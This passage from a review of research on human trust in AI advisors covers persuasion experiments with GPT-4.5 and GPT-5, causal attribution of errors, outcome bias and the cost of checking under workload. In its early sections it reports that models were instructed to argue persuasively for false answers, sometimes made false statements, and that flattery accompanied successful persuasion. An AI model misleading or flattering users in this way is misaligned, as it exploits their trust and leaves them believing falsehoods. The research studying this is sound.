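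The hints persuaded far fewer people than the conversations did (17 against 42 percent overall), but students learned from feedback about hints too. Based on the raw percentages, the odds of switching were about eight times as high when the advisor had a perfect record as when it had a hopeless one in conversation, and about five times as high with hints. The difference between these effects could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have learned how valid a cue the advisor's answer was, in the sense of Brunswik's lens model, without forming any closer relationship with the advisor. That interpretation depends partly on the choice of measure, because the record's effect on students' confidence was about twice as large in conversation as with hints, although this difference was barely significant.

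These experiments made learning very easy in one way, because the best advisor in each was always right and the worst was always wrong. A person can tell two such advisors apart after only four outcomes. Real products differ less, so a user who checked four answers from each of two fairly accurate machines would often see no mistake from either.

In another way, the task was unusually hard. Pescetelli and Yeung had found that people without feedback can judge an advisor by its agreement with answers they feel sure of. Jones and colleagues removed that signal by making the students right on two of the first four questions and wrong on the other two, so the advisor that was always right and the advisor that was always wrong each agreed with the student twice. A user who knows more about her questions than these students did would have more evidence for judging an advisor. But confidence was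 a poor guide on these questions anyway, since 45 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

### Trust that starts high

Many students followed the advisor from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to distrust it until it proved itself. In Experiment 1, where students received feedback, the advisor that was always right persuaded 80 percent of the students who disagreed with it on the first question and 95 percent on the fourth. Over the same questions, the share fell from 77 to 54 percent for the advisor that was right half the time, and from 56 to 35 percent for the one that was always wrong. In Experiment 2, where students received no feedback, the share did not change systematically in any group. The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lower it only when they get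 evidence of error.

Research on human advisors had already found a similar asymmetry. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reported that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly, and that an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. It also found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, which it attributed to people knowing their own reasons but not the advisor's. An advisor that can argue its case at any length removes some of that disadvantage, which may be one reason conversations persuaded so many more students than hints.

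Feedback seems able to raise trust as well as lower it, so the claim that people only lose trust is a little too strong. In Experiment 3, the advisor that was always right persuaded 67 percent of students with feedback and 38 percent without it. The students in that experiment felt sure of their answers and didn't give way easily, which left room for trust to grow. In Experiment 2, about 90 percent switched without any feedback, so trust had hardly any room to grow.

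Experiment 4 tested the claim directly with adults recruited online, using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5. All participants received feedback. GPT-5 was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and participants felt about equally sure of their answers to the first four questions and the last. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it. When it had been right in all of the first four, it persuaded 90 percent in the last, but the increase was not statistically significant. GPT-5 usually argued for the truth in the first conversation but only half the time in the last, which made the comparison uneven. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations in which it argued for the truth about equally often, the rate rose from 74 to 90 percent. They had not planned this comparison in advance, and the increase was again uncertain when they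 used a larger set of first conversations as the baseline.

In the same experiment, 140 of the 263 decision-makers talked to GPT-5 and 123 talked to another participant, whom the researchers had told which answer to defend. Over all five conversations, people's final answer matched the advisor's 83 percent of the time with GPT-5 and 65 percent of the time with a human advisor. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent of people after a perfect record and 55 percent after a mixed one. Human advisors persuaded 51 and 45 percent, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

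Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in language models than in people. The label "AI" can't explain much of it, because the researchers called every advisor "an advisor", and 53 percent of those who talked to a person thought they were talking to an AI. The content of the messages is a likelier explanation. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors'. When arguing for a right answer, GPT-5 made a false statement in about 5 percent of conversations, while human advisors did so in 35 percent. One human advisor defended a correct answer by claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A person who hears such an argument and then learns that the answer was right has little reason to think highly of the advisor's judgement. The human advisors were also amateurs who had to argue against their own first answer about half the time, so the result is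 weak evidence of how GPT-5 would compare with a knowledgeable friend.

### Feedback compared with explanations

Much of the earlier research on trust in AI focused on interpretability, which means showing users what led a model to its answer. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) compared interpretability with outcome feedback in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, which came out in 2024 as *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. They ran the same experiment with 800 people from one online panel and 711 from another. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then saw a model's estimate for each couple and could revise their own.

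Some participants also saw a bar chart of the facts that mattered most to the model, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each revised estimate what the couple had actually done. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice,

(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate).

If a user first estimates 40 percent, sees the model's estimate of 80 percent and then settles on 60 percent, she has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its estimate.

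Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The two kinds of chart raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of those four estimates was clearly above zero. Feedback worked about equally well with and without a chart.

Feedback increased reliance in this experiment, as it should when a model is more accurate than its users, which this one was on average. But people's predictions improved only modestly. The experiment also can't show what people learned from the feedback. Someone who finds out that a couple wanted a second date learns whether the model was right and whether her own first estimate was accurate. She may have moved towards the model because she trusted it more or because she trusted her own judgment less.

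A later study, Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues, allows a loose comparison because its conversations gave students reasons and its hints did not. Students were more persuaded when they were given reasons, whether the advisor had been right or wrong. With feedback, how persuaded they were depended on the advisor's record. However, a persuasive conversation differs from a chart of a model's inputs, and the reasons in these conversations were often false.

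### Signals that can replace feedback

The details of the task help explain why Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants could judge advisors without feedback. According to Jones and colleagues, participants guessed the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US Constitution, and received a best guess and a range as advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger thought that participants might have used three signals. A range as wide as 1100 to 2020 suggests that the advisor has no idea. A best guess of 1450 is absurd to anyone who knows roughly when the United States was founded. A guess of 1778 is close enough to the true date, 1787, to jog a person's partial memory of it, which she can then use to judge the advisor.

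Users learn much less from the answer to a two-choice question, because a wrong answer looks just like a right one. An advisor that can talk may also explain away an answer that would otherwise have looked implausible. The tenant's situation has some of both kinds of task. She would know something had gone wrong if the app gave the rent as €70,000 a month, but she could easily miss a dropped "not", because the sentence would still read normally.

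People can fail to spot a bad advisor even when the task is guessing dates. *Advice-taking in the Dates task*, an appendix to Matt Jaquiery's doctoral thesis, describes a small experiment with one advisor whose guesses clustered around the correct year and another whose guesses clustered around the participant's own. The accurate advisor was off by 4 years on average and the agreeing advisor by 17. Among the 29 people in the main analysis, those with feedback gave the accurate advisor more than twice the weight of the agreeing one (0.67 against 0.29), while those without feedback weighted the two about equally (0.60 and 0.65). Two of Yaniv and Kleinberger's three signals were largely missing, because both advisors gave ranges of the same width and the agreeing advisor's guesses would rarely have looked absurd to the participant.

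The wider evidence on human advisors is mixed. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) found that people can tell accurate from inaccurate advice even without feedback. But when they had to choose between an accurate advisor and an agreeable one, people with feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while preferences varied widely among people without it.

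Jones and colleagues also found signs that people can detect false claims without feedback. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, before the advisor had a track record, it persuaded 88 percent of disagreeing students when it argued for the truth and 54 percent when it argued for a falsehood. Pooling all four experiments, the researchers estimated this advantage for true claims at about 17 percentage points for people who were 90 percent confident in their first answer and about 1 point for those who were 50 percent confident. Nearly all of this advantage came from people whose first answer was right, who became harder to mislead as their confidence rose.

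In Experiment 3, students without feedback were much more likely to accept true claims than false ones during the first four conversations (81 versus 48 percent), but students who saw only hints were not. Discussion seems to expose some false claims that look plausible on their own. Part of the effect may also arise because the models sometimes abandoned an answer they were supposed to defend. They did so in 8 percent of conversations where the answer was false and in only 1 of 1,467 where it was true. When Jones and colleagues excluded these conversations, the overall advantage for true claims fell just short of statistical significance, though it depended more strongly on confidence.

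Users who have no knowledge of their own get little help from this, and they are also open to signals unrelated to the truth. In the conversations where people began by disagreeing with a language model, flattery was more consistently associated with persuasion than anything else the researchers coded. The odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high when the model's first message contained flattery. The flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the persuasion. People who described themselves as more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade, but people who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly harder.

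### Errors noticed but not held against the advisor

Students in Experiment 2 whose advisor was always wrong often resisted its false claims in the early conversations. Yet on the last question, they followed it as often as students whose advisor had always been right. They had rejected some of its answers without concluding that it was a bad advisor.

Students without feedback could tell to some extent that one advisor was better, but this did not affect what they did on the last question. When they later rated how often the advisor said things that were wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the advisor that was always right 3.0 and the other two 4.0 each. In Experiment 3, students without feedback did not rate the two advisors differently on this scale, although after conversations they did judge the one that was always wrong to be less persuasive and more deceptive.

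Students' opinions and behaviour still differed when they received feedback. In Experiment 1, they rated the reliability of the advisor that was always wrong at only 2.5 out of 7, although most of them had just followed it.

Jones and colleagues suggest that students who felt sure of an answer were confident enough to keep it, but not to think less of the advisor for disagreeing. If so, the tenant would need even stronger evidence to think less of the app, because she can always attribute anything that seems odd in its version of a letter to the way the landlord writes.

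The percentages may not carry over to everyday use. Experiments 1 to 3 used students at a single American university, who earned nothing extra for correct answers. They had five short conversations in one sitting, whereas a regular chatbot user may have hundreds over several months. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since deprecated, had instructions to argue persuasively for an assigned answer, whether it was true or false. A chatbot that errs without such instructions might hedge or contradict itself, which would give users more signs of the error. Experiment 4 used older participants and a newer model, but everyone in it received feedback, so the finding that people fail to learn without feedback comes only from the student experiments. In daily life, users also rarely get a clear verdict on each answer from a source they trust completely.

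Even students who received that kind of verdict did not learn why the advisor was wrong. After Experiment 1, they rated how likely it was that the advisor had made errors or had incorrect information, and how likely that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. For the advisor that was always wrong, the averages were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The model could have answered the questions correctly and argued for wrong answers only because the researchers told it to, but the students rated error as about equally likely.

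## How users decide what caused an error or a success

A user who learns that a machine was wrong still does not know what to expect from it next. Suppose the tenant's landlord telephones, and a neighbour who speaks his language explains that the lease did not renew automatically, contrary to the app's translation of his letter. The app may be bad at the language in general, or good at everyday letters and bad at legal ones. The tenant's photograph may have been blurred, or the landlord may have written so carelessly that a human translator would have made the same mistake. She should treat the next letter differently in each case, but she cannot tell from the call which explanation is right.

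A user's judgement of what went wrong is a causal attribution, and it can be mistaken. *The attribution of success when using navigation aids* distinguishes psychological attribution from finding out what actually triggered an event. Even the students who learned for certain that their advisor was wrong still had to decide why.

### Where a cause lies and whether it lasts

In the 1950s, the psychologist Fritz Heider described how ordinary people explain behaviour by looking for a cause in either the person or the situation. If a man fails to row across a lake, he may be weak or the wind may be strong. When someone uses a machine, the cause of an error or a success may lie in the machine, the user or the situation, which includes the task.

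Bernard Weiner, who studied how pupils explain their marks, also asked whether a cause is stable, meaning it will still be there next time. These are the possible causes of the tenant's wrong translation:

| Where the cause lies | Lasting cause | Passing cause |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | The app handles legal terms badly | A faulty update, which the maker withdrew the next day |
| The user | She doesn't know how to photograph a page with two columns | Her hand shook |
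| The situation | The landlord's handwriting is hard to read | Coffee had stained this letter |

If the cause is lasting, she has reason to expect more errors. Knowing where the cause lies helps her decide whether to change the app, the way she takes photographs, or which letters she takes to the neighbour. Weiner also asked whether anyone could have controlled the cause, which matters more for blame than for prediction.

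Harold Kelley proposed that people choose among causes by comparing cases. The tenant could ask whether other apps also mistranslate this letter, whether this app mistranslates other letters, and whether it mistranslates this letter every time. If other apps also fail on this letter and this app does well on everything else, the letter probably caused the error. If other apps translate it correctly and this one fails on letter after letter, the app is probably the cause. If the error disappears on a second attempt, the cause was probably temporary.

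All three comparisons require someone who can recognize a wrong translation. The tenant could partly make the third by photographing the letter again and checking whether the two translations contradict each other, but a match would prove little.

Kelley also described discounting, in which people become less sure of one cause when they learn of another that would have produced the result on its own. If the tenant discovers that her photograph was blurred, she will blame the app less. This reasoning is often sound, and simple arithmetic can show how much discounting is justified.

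### How much an error reveals

Suppose a user has a machine that is equally likely to be good or poor. A good machine errs on 5 percent of easy cases and 40 percent of hard ones, while a poor machine errs on 30 percent of easy cases and 50 percent of hard ones. With even odds at the start, the chance that the machine is good after an error is

*g* / (*g* + *p*),

where *g* is how often a good machine errs on such cases and *p* is how often a poor one does. For a correct answer, the same formula applies to the rates of correct answers.

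| What the user knows about the case | Good machine errs | Poor machine errs | Chance the machine is good after an error | Chance it is good after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was easy | 5% | 30% | 14% | 58% |
| It was hard | 40% | 50% | 44% | 55% |
| Nothing, and both kinds are equally common | 22.5% | 40% | 36% | 56% |

The same error can therefore leave her nearly sure that the machine is poor or hardly change her mind. Her estimate of the chance that it is good rises from 36 to 44 percent if she learns that the case was hard, which is an example of discounting, and falls to 14 percent if she learns that it was easy.

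But 44 percent is still less than the 50 percent she started with. A user can discount most of an error on a hard case, but not all of it, because a poor machine fails on hard cases somewhat more often than a good one. She would be right to dismiss the error altogether only if both machines would have failed equally often, for example because her thumb was over the lens when she photographed the letter.

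A user who sees an error can guess that the case was probably hard, even if she knows nothing else about it. Averaged over the two machines, hard cases produce errors 45 percent of the time and easy ones 17.5 percent, so 72 percent of errors come from hard cases. Her estimate of 36 percent already includes that guess, so she should not lower the weight of the error a second time for that reason.

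Users learn much less from a correct answer than from an error. On easy cases, it takes six correct answers to make up for one error. A user may therefore be judging the machine fairly even if their trust falls further after an error than it rises after a success.

In this example, "easy" means easy for a machine. A user normally knows only what is easy for her.

### Errors on tasks that people find easy

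People seem to expect a machine that fails at easy tasks to fail at hard ones too, as they would expect of a colleague. In two target-detection experiments, users whose aid missed targets that people could easily spot lost trust in it on difficult targets as well. They disagreed with it more on the difficult trials than people whose aid had erred only on those, and their overall performance suffered. In the first experiment, one aid failed only on easy trials, so its users relied on it less on the difficult trials, where it could have helped them.

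Their inference would have been reasonable about a person, but machines can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard, a pattern AI researchers call a jagged frontier. A language model may miscount the letters in a common word yet summarize a long report competently. How hard a task is for people may not help predict whether such a machine will succeed. If the good machine in the example erred on 22.5 percent of cases and the poor one on 40 percent, both for cases people find easy and for cases they find hard, the user's estimate after an error would be 36 percent regardless of the case's difficulty.

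Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people respond when AI fails at easy tasks but succeeds at harder ones. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex, depending on the group.

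Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on eight new diagrams. For each diagram, a program drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price, wrote a description for the tool, and earned 50 cents if the diagram came out right. The best bid for someone who is indifferent to risk is 50 cents times her estimated chance of success, so the bids measure reliance with money at stake.

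Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. They were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more, because earlier experiments by Papenmeier and others and by Raux and Dreyfuss had found that people judge a system less accurate after errors on easy tasks.

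Errors on simple diagrams should not necessarily have lowered the average bid. Both groups saw the same number of errors, and the group that saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on all the complex ones. The new diagrams ranged from simple to complex, so a sensible bidder in that group would offer less for the simple ones and more for the complex ones, and her average bid might barely change. The average cannot show whether people adjusted their bids this way.

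The null result also doesn't rule out a true difference of 3 cents, which is about how much two extra errors lowered bids for the tool. Easy errors seemed to lower people's general opinion of AI, measured with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", but the effect was small and would not have been significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Perhaps people who follow the subject have already heard that these systems fail on unexpected tasks.

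Participants' bids responded only weakly to the number of errors they saw. The tool's demonstrated accuracy fell from 90 percent in the best condition to 50 percent in the worst, but bids fell only from 27 to 21 cents, which corresponds to a drop of 12 percentage points in the expected chance of success. Part of this weak response may be reasonable, because participants had seen only ten examples and may have doubted that their own descriptions would work as well as the ones in the demonstration.

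### When the result colours the judgement

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out, even when the result also depended on other things. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) introduces it with a story similar to this one. A diagnostic program wrongly clears two men with the same symptoms. One has good insurance and is anxious by nature, so he has a colonoscopy anyway, and doctors remove the growth in time. The other cannot afford the examination, and his cancer progresses. The second man will probably think worse of the program, even though it made the same mistake in both cases.

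In their experiment, 75 people viewed 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 memory trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. After learning whether this final choice was right, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

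When a participant's first choice was right and the aid recommended the wrong picture, trust in the aid fell by an average of 5.0 points if the participant switched to the wrong answer and 3.7 points if the participant kept the right one. The aid made the same error in both cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that people partly forgive an error that does no harm.

The difference may have other causes. Participants chose whether to follow the aid, so the researchers did not assign the outcomes, and the decisions to follow it may have differed from the decisions to overrule it in ways that also affected trust. For example, participants may trust the aid more when they follow it, which leaves more room for that trust to fall. The feedback also concerned the participant's final choice, not the aid's recommendation. Participants who had followed the aid and read "wrong" knew that its recommendation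 was wrong. Those who had overruled it and read "correct" had to infer that the aid had erred, and some may not have made the effort.

After correct recommendations, the outcome made no clear difference to trust. Trust rose by 1.9 points when participants dropped a wrong answer for the aid's and by 1.6 points when they kept their wrong answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that self-serving bias, the tendency to credit oneself for successes and blame outside causes for failures, may have hidden an effect. It would lead people to give the aid too little credit when its advice corrected their mistake. Nobody asked the participants what they thought had caused each result, so this is a guess, and there may have been no effect to hide.

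When the participant ended up wrong after wrong advice, the aid lost 5.0 points if her own first answer had been right and 4.2 if it had been wrong, though this difference fell just short of significance. It would be reasonable to penalize the aid less when she had also failed, because the pictures were probably hard to tell apart.

Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected her and by 1.2 when she was already right. Difficulty explains this less well, because in the worked example success on a hard case is slightly weaker evidence of a good machine than success on an easy one. She may be responding to how useful the advice was. Usefulness is a sensible basis for deciding whether to rely on the aid, since the standard for reliance compares the aid's accuracy with her own. It is a poor measure of the aid's accuracy on its own.

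In otherwise matching situations, trust fell about three times as far after an error as it rose after a success, which Yang and colleagues describe as a greater impact of failures. For a user trying to work out whether an aid is right 90 or 70 percent of the time, one error should count as much as four or five correct answers, because the worse aid makes three times as many errors but gives only about a fifth fewer correct answers. The comparison is loose because a trust rating is not a probability, but it gives no sign that people overreacted to errors. With feedback on every trial, outcome bias did not stop people from telling the aids apart. By the last trial, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 for the aids that were right 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time.

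*Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* found a similar effect of outcomes among 35 students who compared rotated shapes. The students repeated the task 60 times, each time choosing one of five shapes, seeing an aid's prediction and then giving a final answer. Their trust in the aid fell more when their final answer was wrong. They lost some trust even when the aid was correct and they got the answer wrong by rejecting its advice, which means they blamed the aid for their own decision.

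In the rotated-shape experiment, the aid lost the most trust when it endorsed a student's wrong answer. In the picture experiment, the aid if anything lost less trust when it made the same mistake as the participant. People's expectations of the machine may explain the difference. The rotated-shape task stood in for a pharmacy system that checks whether a pharmacist has put the right pills in a bottle. Such a system exists to catch mistakes, so a pharmacist who has made one will not excuse the system for missing it just because it was an easy mistake to make. The rotated-shape task also had five possible answers, compared with two in the picture task, so a shared mistake was harder to attribute to chance.

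### Blaming oneself

Self-serving bias implies that users will blame machines for failures and take credit for successes. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* cites research in which people did tend to blame automation for bad outcomes and were reluctant to credit it for good ones.

By contrast, *Equipment malfunctions and attribution of causality* (2000) reported a telephone survey in which 71 percent of 600 Florida residents said trouble with a new piece of equipment would more likely come from their own inability to work it properly than from a manufacturing fault. Twenty-four percent blamed the machine. Older people and people with high incomes were more likely to blame themselves, while those with middle incomes were more likely to blame the machine.

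The survey did not involve a malfunction with a known cause, so it cannot show that these people were wrong. Most new appliances work, and most owners have at some point pressed the wrong button, so a person with a new video recorder in 2000 had good reason to suspect herself first. The question also concerned equipment that people operate, whereas the aids in the laboratory gave advice, and someone who receives a wrong recommendation has done nothing that could have caused it.

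Chatbots fall somewhere between the two because the user writes the question. If an answer is wrong, either the chatbot failed or the user asked badly, and Anthis and colleagues note that users are often unsure which. If she rewrites the question and gets a correct answer, she will naturally conclude that her first wording was the problem. But a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so the second answer may have been better by luck. To check, she would have to submit the original wording several more times and see how often it failed. This is Kelley's third comparison, and it works only for someone who can recognize the correct answer.

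Self-blame protects a machine's reputation just as a difficult task does. An error that the user caused is no evidence against the machine, so the chance that the machine is good stays at 50 percent. But if she blames herself when the machine failed on an easy case, her estimate also stays at 50 percent when it should fall to 14 percent. She may then work on writing better questions when she should replace the machine.

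### How observers assign responsibility

Other people also judge what went wrong, and they usually know less about the situation than the user does. Correspondence bias is the tendency to explain a person's behaviour by her character and neglect her circumstances. *Attribution Biases and Trust Development in Physical Human-Machine Coordination* (Hsiung, 2019) reviews how this bias applies to machines. Bonnie Muir argued in 1987 that people will attribute a machine's unpredictable behaviour to the machine itself even when its surroundings are the main cause. For example, people might blame a delivery robot for swerving when the main cause was a wet floor.

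Observers can make the same mistake about a person working with the machine. In a hospital study by Kim and Hinds, which Hsiung describes, nurses worked alongside an autonomous robot. When it made an error or did something inexplicable, they often blamed a co-worker for having done something to it. The nurses could not see why the robot had failed, and a colleague's carelessness was an easy explanation to imagine.

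When a bad machine-translated letter goes out, a manager may likewise blame the employee who approved it and overlook the quota of five hundred letters a day.

Knowing the result makes an investigator's judgement even harsher. Yang and colleagues summarize research on outcome bias since the late 1980s, in which people rated the same decision as worse when it happened to lead to a bad result. In some experiments, they did so even though they knew the probabilities from the start. Hindsight bias adds to this, because people who know what happened tend to overestimate how likely it was. An investigator who knows that a translation was wrong will find it hard to imagine how it looked to an employee who had approved thousands of similar ones without trouble.

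Hsiung also distinguishes finding a cause from assigning blame. The firm may be right to hold the employee responsible because checking was her job, even though the error arose in the software. But if the manager dismisses her and looks no further, he learns nothing about the software, and her replacement will receive the same kind of faulty letters.

### A lesson or an excuse

When makers explain why a machine fails, they influence what users see as the cause of its errors. For example, telling users that an app often misreads handwriting suggests that the handwriting is partly to blame. Researchers have found evidence both that such information improves trust and that it inflates trust.

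*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three more studies in which students searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier. Once the students had seen the automated aid make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. That explanation made students trust and rely on the aid more, even when its performance did not justify this.

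The explanation reduced disuse of good aids but increased misuse of bad ones. An explanation can have both effects if it doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. For example, if researchers tell a student that her detector sometimes mistakes shadows for people, she can blame a shadow when she sees an error, whether the detector is good or bad. Unless she also looks for shadows in the next photograph, she will accept more of the detector's answers, both right and wrong.

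In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso had 225 people search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid whose reliability varied. People who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more than others did, both when the aid became more reliable and when it became less reliable. When the researchers changed what people took to be the cause of the aid's errors, this difference disappeared.

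Pop and his colleagues conclude that attributing errors to something outside the automation helps people understand in which tasks and situations it is more or less reliable, and that this may lead to more appropriate trust. Their result concerns how sensitive trust is to changes in performance, whereas Dzindolet and colleagues found a change in the overall level of trust. The two findings are compatible, because a user could trust a poor machine too much and still notice when it got worse.

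In the worked example, knowing the cause of an error helps a user decide where to rely on her machine, even if she never finds out whether it is good. After the machine errs once on a hard case, she should expect it to err on about 19 percent of easy cases and 46 percent of hard ones. Suppose she would err on 35 percent of either kind by herself, and the two kinds are equally common. She will be wrong about 32 percent of the time if she follows the machine on every case, but only about 27 percent if she follows it on the easy cases and answers the hard ones herself. Knowing where to rely on the machine helps her more here than a slightly better estimate of its overall quality would.

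A user can overrate a machine if she believes false excuses for its errors. Suppose the machine makes three errors on easy cases, and each time its maker tells her that the case was unusually hard. If she believes this, she will still give the machine about a 34 percent chance of being good, while someone who knew the cases were easy would give it less than half a percent.

A user can learn from an explanation of an error only if the explanation is true, and often she cannot check it any more than she could check the answer. An explanation that would fit any error deserves little weight. If a maker blames "unusual input" every time, the phrase is no more informative than a warning shown beside every answer. A claim that the app fails on handwriting is more useful because she can test it on typed letters. If the app also makes errors on those, handwriting is not the whole problem.

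Many machines now produce such explanations themselves. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* distinguishes messages in which an AI health service takes responsibility for a failure, for example by citing inaccurate data, from messages that blame outside conditions or human interference. It reports that earlier studies mostly, but not always, found that taking responsibility helps restore trust. In work that Hsiung cites, users trusted a robot less when it assigned blame for errors. These studies measure which responses people prefer after a failure. A chatbot can apologize or deny fault regardless of what went wrong, so users have no reason to treat either response as evidence of the cause without a further check.

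In *Alexa, how can I trust you again?*, Harris (2023) had participants read about an AI teammate that had let its team down and then either apologized or denied wrongdoing. They judged the cause of its behaviour to be more lasting after a denial. Under Weiner's theory, people who think a cause will last should also expect less improvement, but most of Harris's predictions about such links were not supported. A second study with live teams had too few participants to be conclusive. A message may therefore change what people say about a cause without changing what they expect from the machine.

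Even a true explanation of an error helps only if the user can recognize the condition that causes it before she relies on the answer, has a better option when that happens, and has enough attention for both. A distracted user may lack that attention. If hard cases make up most of her work, the explanation should not reassure her. For example, an app that fails only on handwriting is still a bad app for someone whose landlord writes everything by hand.

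Which explanation the tenant gets matters more than how complete it is. If the maker tells her that the app often misreads handwriting, she can recognise handwritten letters without knowing the language and take them to her neighbour. A warning that the app confuses two forms of the verb may be equally true, but she would have to read the letter to know when to worry.

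## How workload changes checking and trust

The tenant can take a handwritten letter to her neighbour only if she has time. On a morning when her child is ill and she is late for work, she may act on the app's translation without asking him. The natural sound of the English may also sway her more than usual, since she can notice it without effort. If the translation is wrong, she may blame the app without considering the blurred photograph she gave it. Workload could reduce her checking, increase the weight she gives to easy cues, or make her worse at working out why a translation is wrong, and it could do any of these without the others. These effects are not equally harmful, because skipping a check is sometimes the right decision.

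### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the neighbour is willing to look over any letter she sends him. Let *q* be the chance that the translation contains a mistake that matters, *d* the chance that he finds it, *L* the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* what the check costs her in time and trouble. The check pays when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If *q* is 0.05, *d* is 0.8 and *L* is €50, the check saves her €2 on average. On a quiet Sunday, sending the neighbour the letter and waiting for his reply takes about €1 worth of her time, so she should check. On the busy morning, the same few minutes cost her €3 because she might miss her train, so she should skip the check. The app, the letter and the neighbour are the same on both days. She follows the same sensible rule each time, although an observer who noticed that she checks only at weekends might call her complacent.

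Being busy is a weaker excuse for not checking when more is at stake. If a mistake would cost her €1,000, the check is worth €40, and she should do it even if she misses the train.

She rarely knows *q*, because nobody tells her which of the app's translations were wrong. But she can still calculate how small *q* must be for skipping the check to make sense, which is *c*/(*dL*). On the busy morning this threshold is 7.5 percent for the €50 letter, and an ordinary translation app may well do better than that. For the €1,000 letter it is 0.375 percent, or about one mistake in 267 letters. Forty letters without apparent trouble give her no reason to believe the app is that good.

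A busy user can also switch to a cheaper check. The tenant doesn't read the language, but she can compare the dates and sums of money in the letter with those in the translation. Suppose this finds 30 percent of mistakes and costs her 20 cents on a Sunday and 60 cents on the busy morning. For the €50 letter, the check is worth 75 cents, which is more than it costs on either day. On the Sunday, asking the neighbour is still better, because it leaves her €1 ahead rather than 55 cents. On the busy morning, it is better to compare the figures instead of asking the neighbour, although she will then miss a dropped "not", because it changes no figures.

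Superficial cues affect the rule through *q*. If the fluent English convinces her that only one in a hundred translations like this is wrong, she will value the neighbour's check at 40 cents and skip it even on the Sunday. This saves her 60 cents if fluent translations are wrong that rarely, but if they are wrong as often as the rest, she has given up a check worth €2 to save €1.

The cue makes no difference to her checking on the busy morning, because she would have skipped the €3 check anyway. It changes her decision only when the check costs between 40 cents and €2. A reassuring cue therefore reduces checking most when the user is moderately busy, with enough time to check but not so much that she would check regardless of the cue.

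For a user with no neighbour or other source of help, *d* is zero, so checking has no value. Workload cannot make her check less, because she could never check, but it can make her less likely to look for someone who reads the language.

The rule also depends on whose costs and losses it includes. The employee who must approve five hundred machine-translated letters in an eight-hour day has just under a minute for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check 96 letters and has to pass the other 404 unchecked. At the error rate above, about 25 of the 500 letters contain a mistake, and 96 random checks will find about four of them. It would be unfair to blame her for not checking the rest, because she had no time to do so.

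Her firm has less of an excuse. At €2 each, 96 checks save €192 a day, so hiring a second checker would save money if she cost less than that. But if the customers bear the losses, the firm saves nothing by hiring her, and it will keep overloading the first employee without its managers realizing that the workload is why she lets so much through.

### Watching less

In the flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people missed an automated routine's failures when they had other tasks, but noticed them easily when monitoring was their only task. Later experiments kept the other tasks and made them harder. Patton describes one by Zhang and Yang in which people spent less time looking at the automated task as the load rose, although their reported trust and their reliance did not change. Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) also found that people looked less under a higher load, but trust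 fell in their experiment.

People who trust a machine less usually watch it more, but Karpinsky's participants watched less as their trust declined. This suggests that trust did not cause the change in watching. They probably watched less because they had to look at the other task.

Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2020), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, repeated the experiment with some changes. Forty people used a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a square while watching four gauges for malfunctions with the help of an alarm. In one of two 20-minute sessions, the force that pushed the target off course acted twice as often. Eye tracking showed no clear difference in how long people looked at the gauges, but after looking at them, people were somewhat more likely to look straight back at the target under the higher load (a probability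 of .46 against .41). They responded wrongly to 26 percent of real malfunctions under the higher load and 19 percent under the lower one, but the evidence for a difference was weak.

Watching the gauges less would have done little harm in this experiment. In each session, the alarm sounded for 14 real malfunctions, gave 6 false alarms, and missed no malfunctions. While it was silent, *q* was zero, so checking the gauges had no benefit. When it sounded, *q* was 0.3, and checking was well worthwhile. Participants were told only that the alarm was imperfect, but they could have learned this pattern through experience. However, someone who checked the gauges only when the alarm sounded would have missed every failure of a routine like the one in Parasuraman's experiment, which sometimes gave no warning of a malfunction.

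### Relying more, and when that is a mistake

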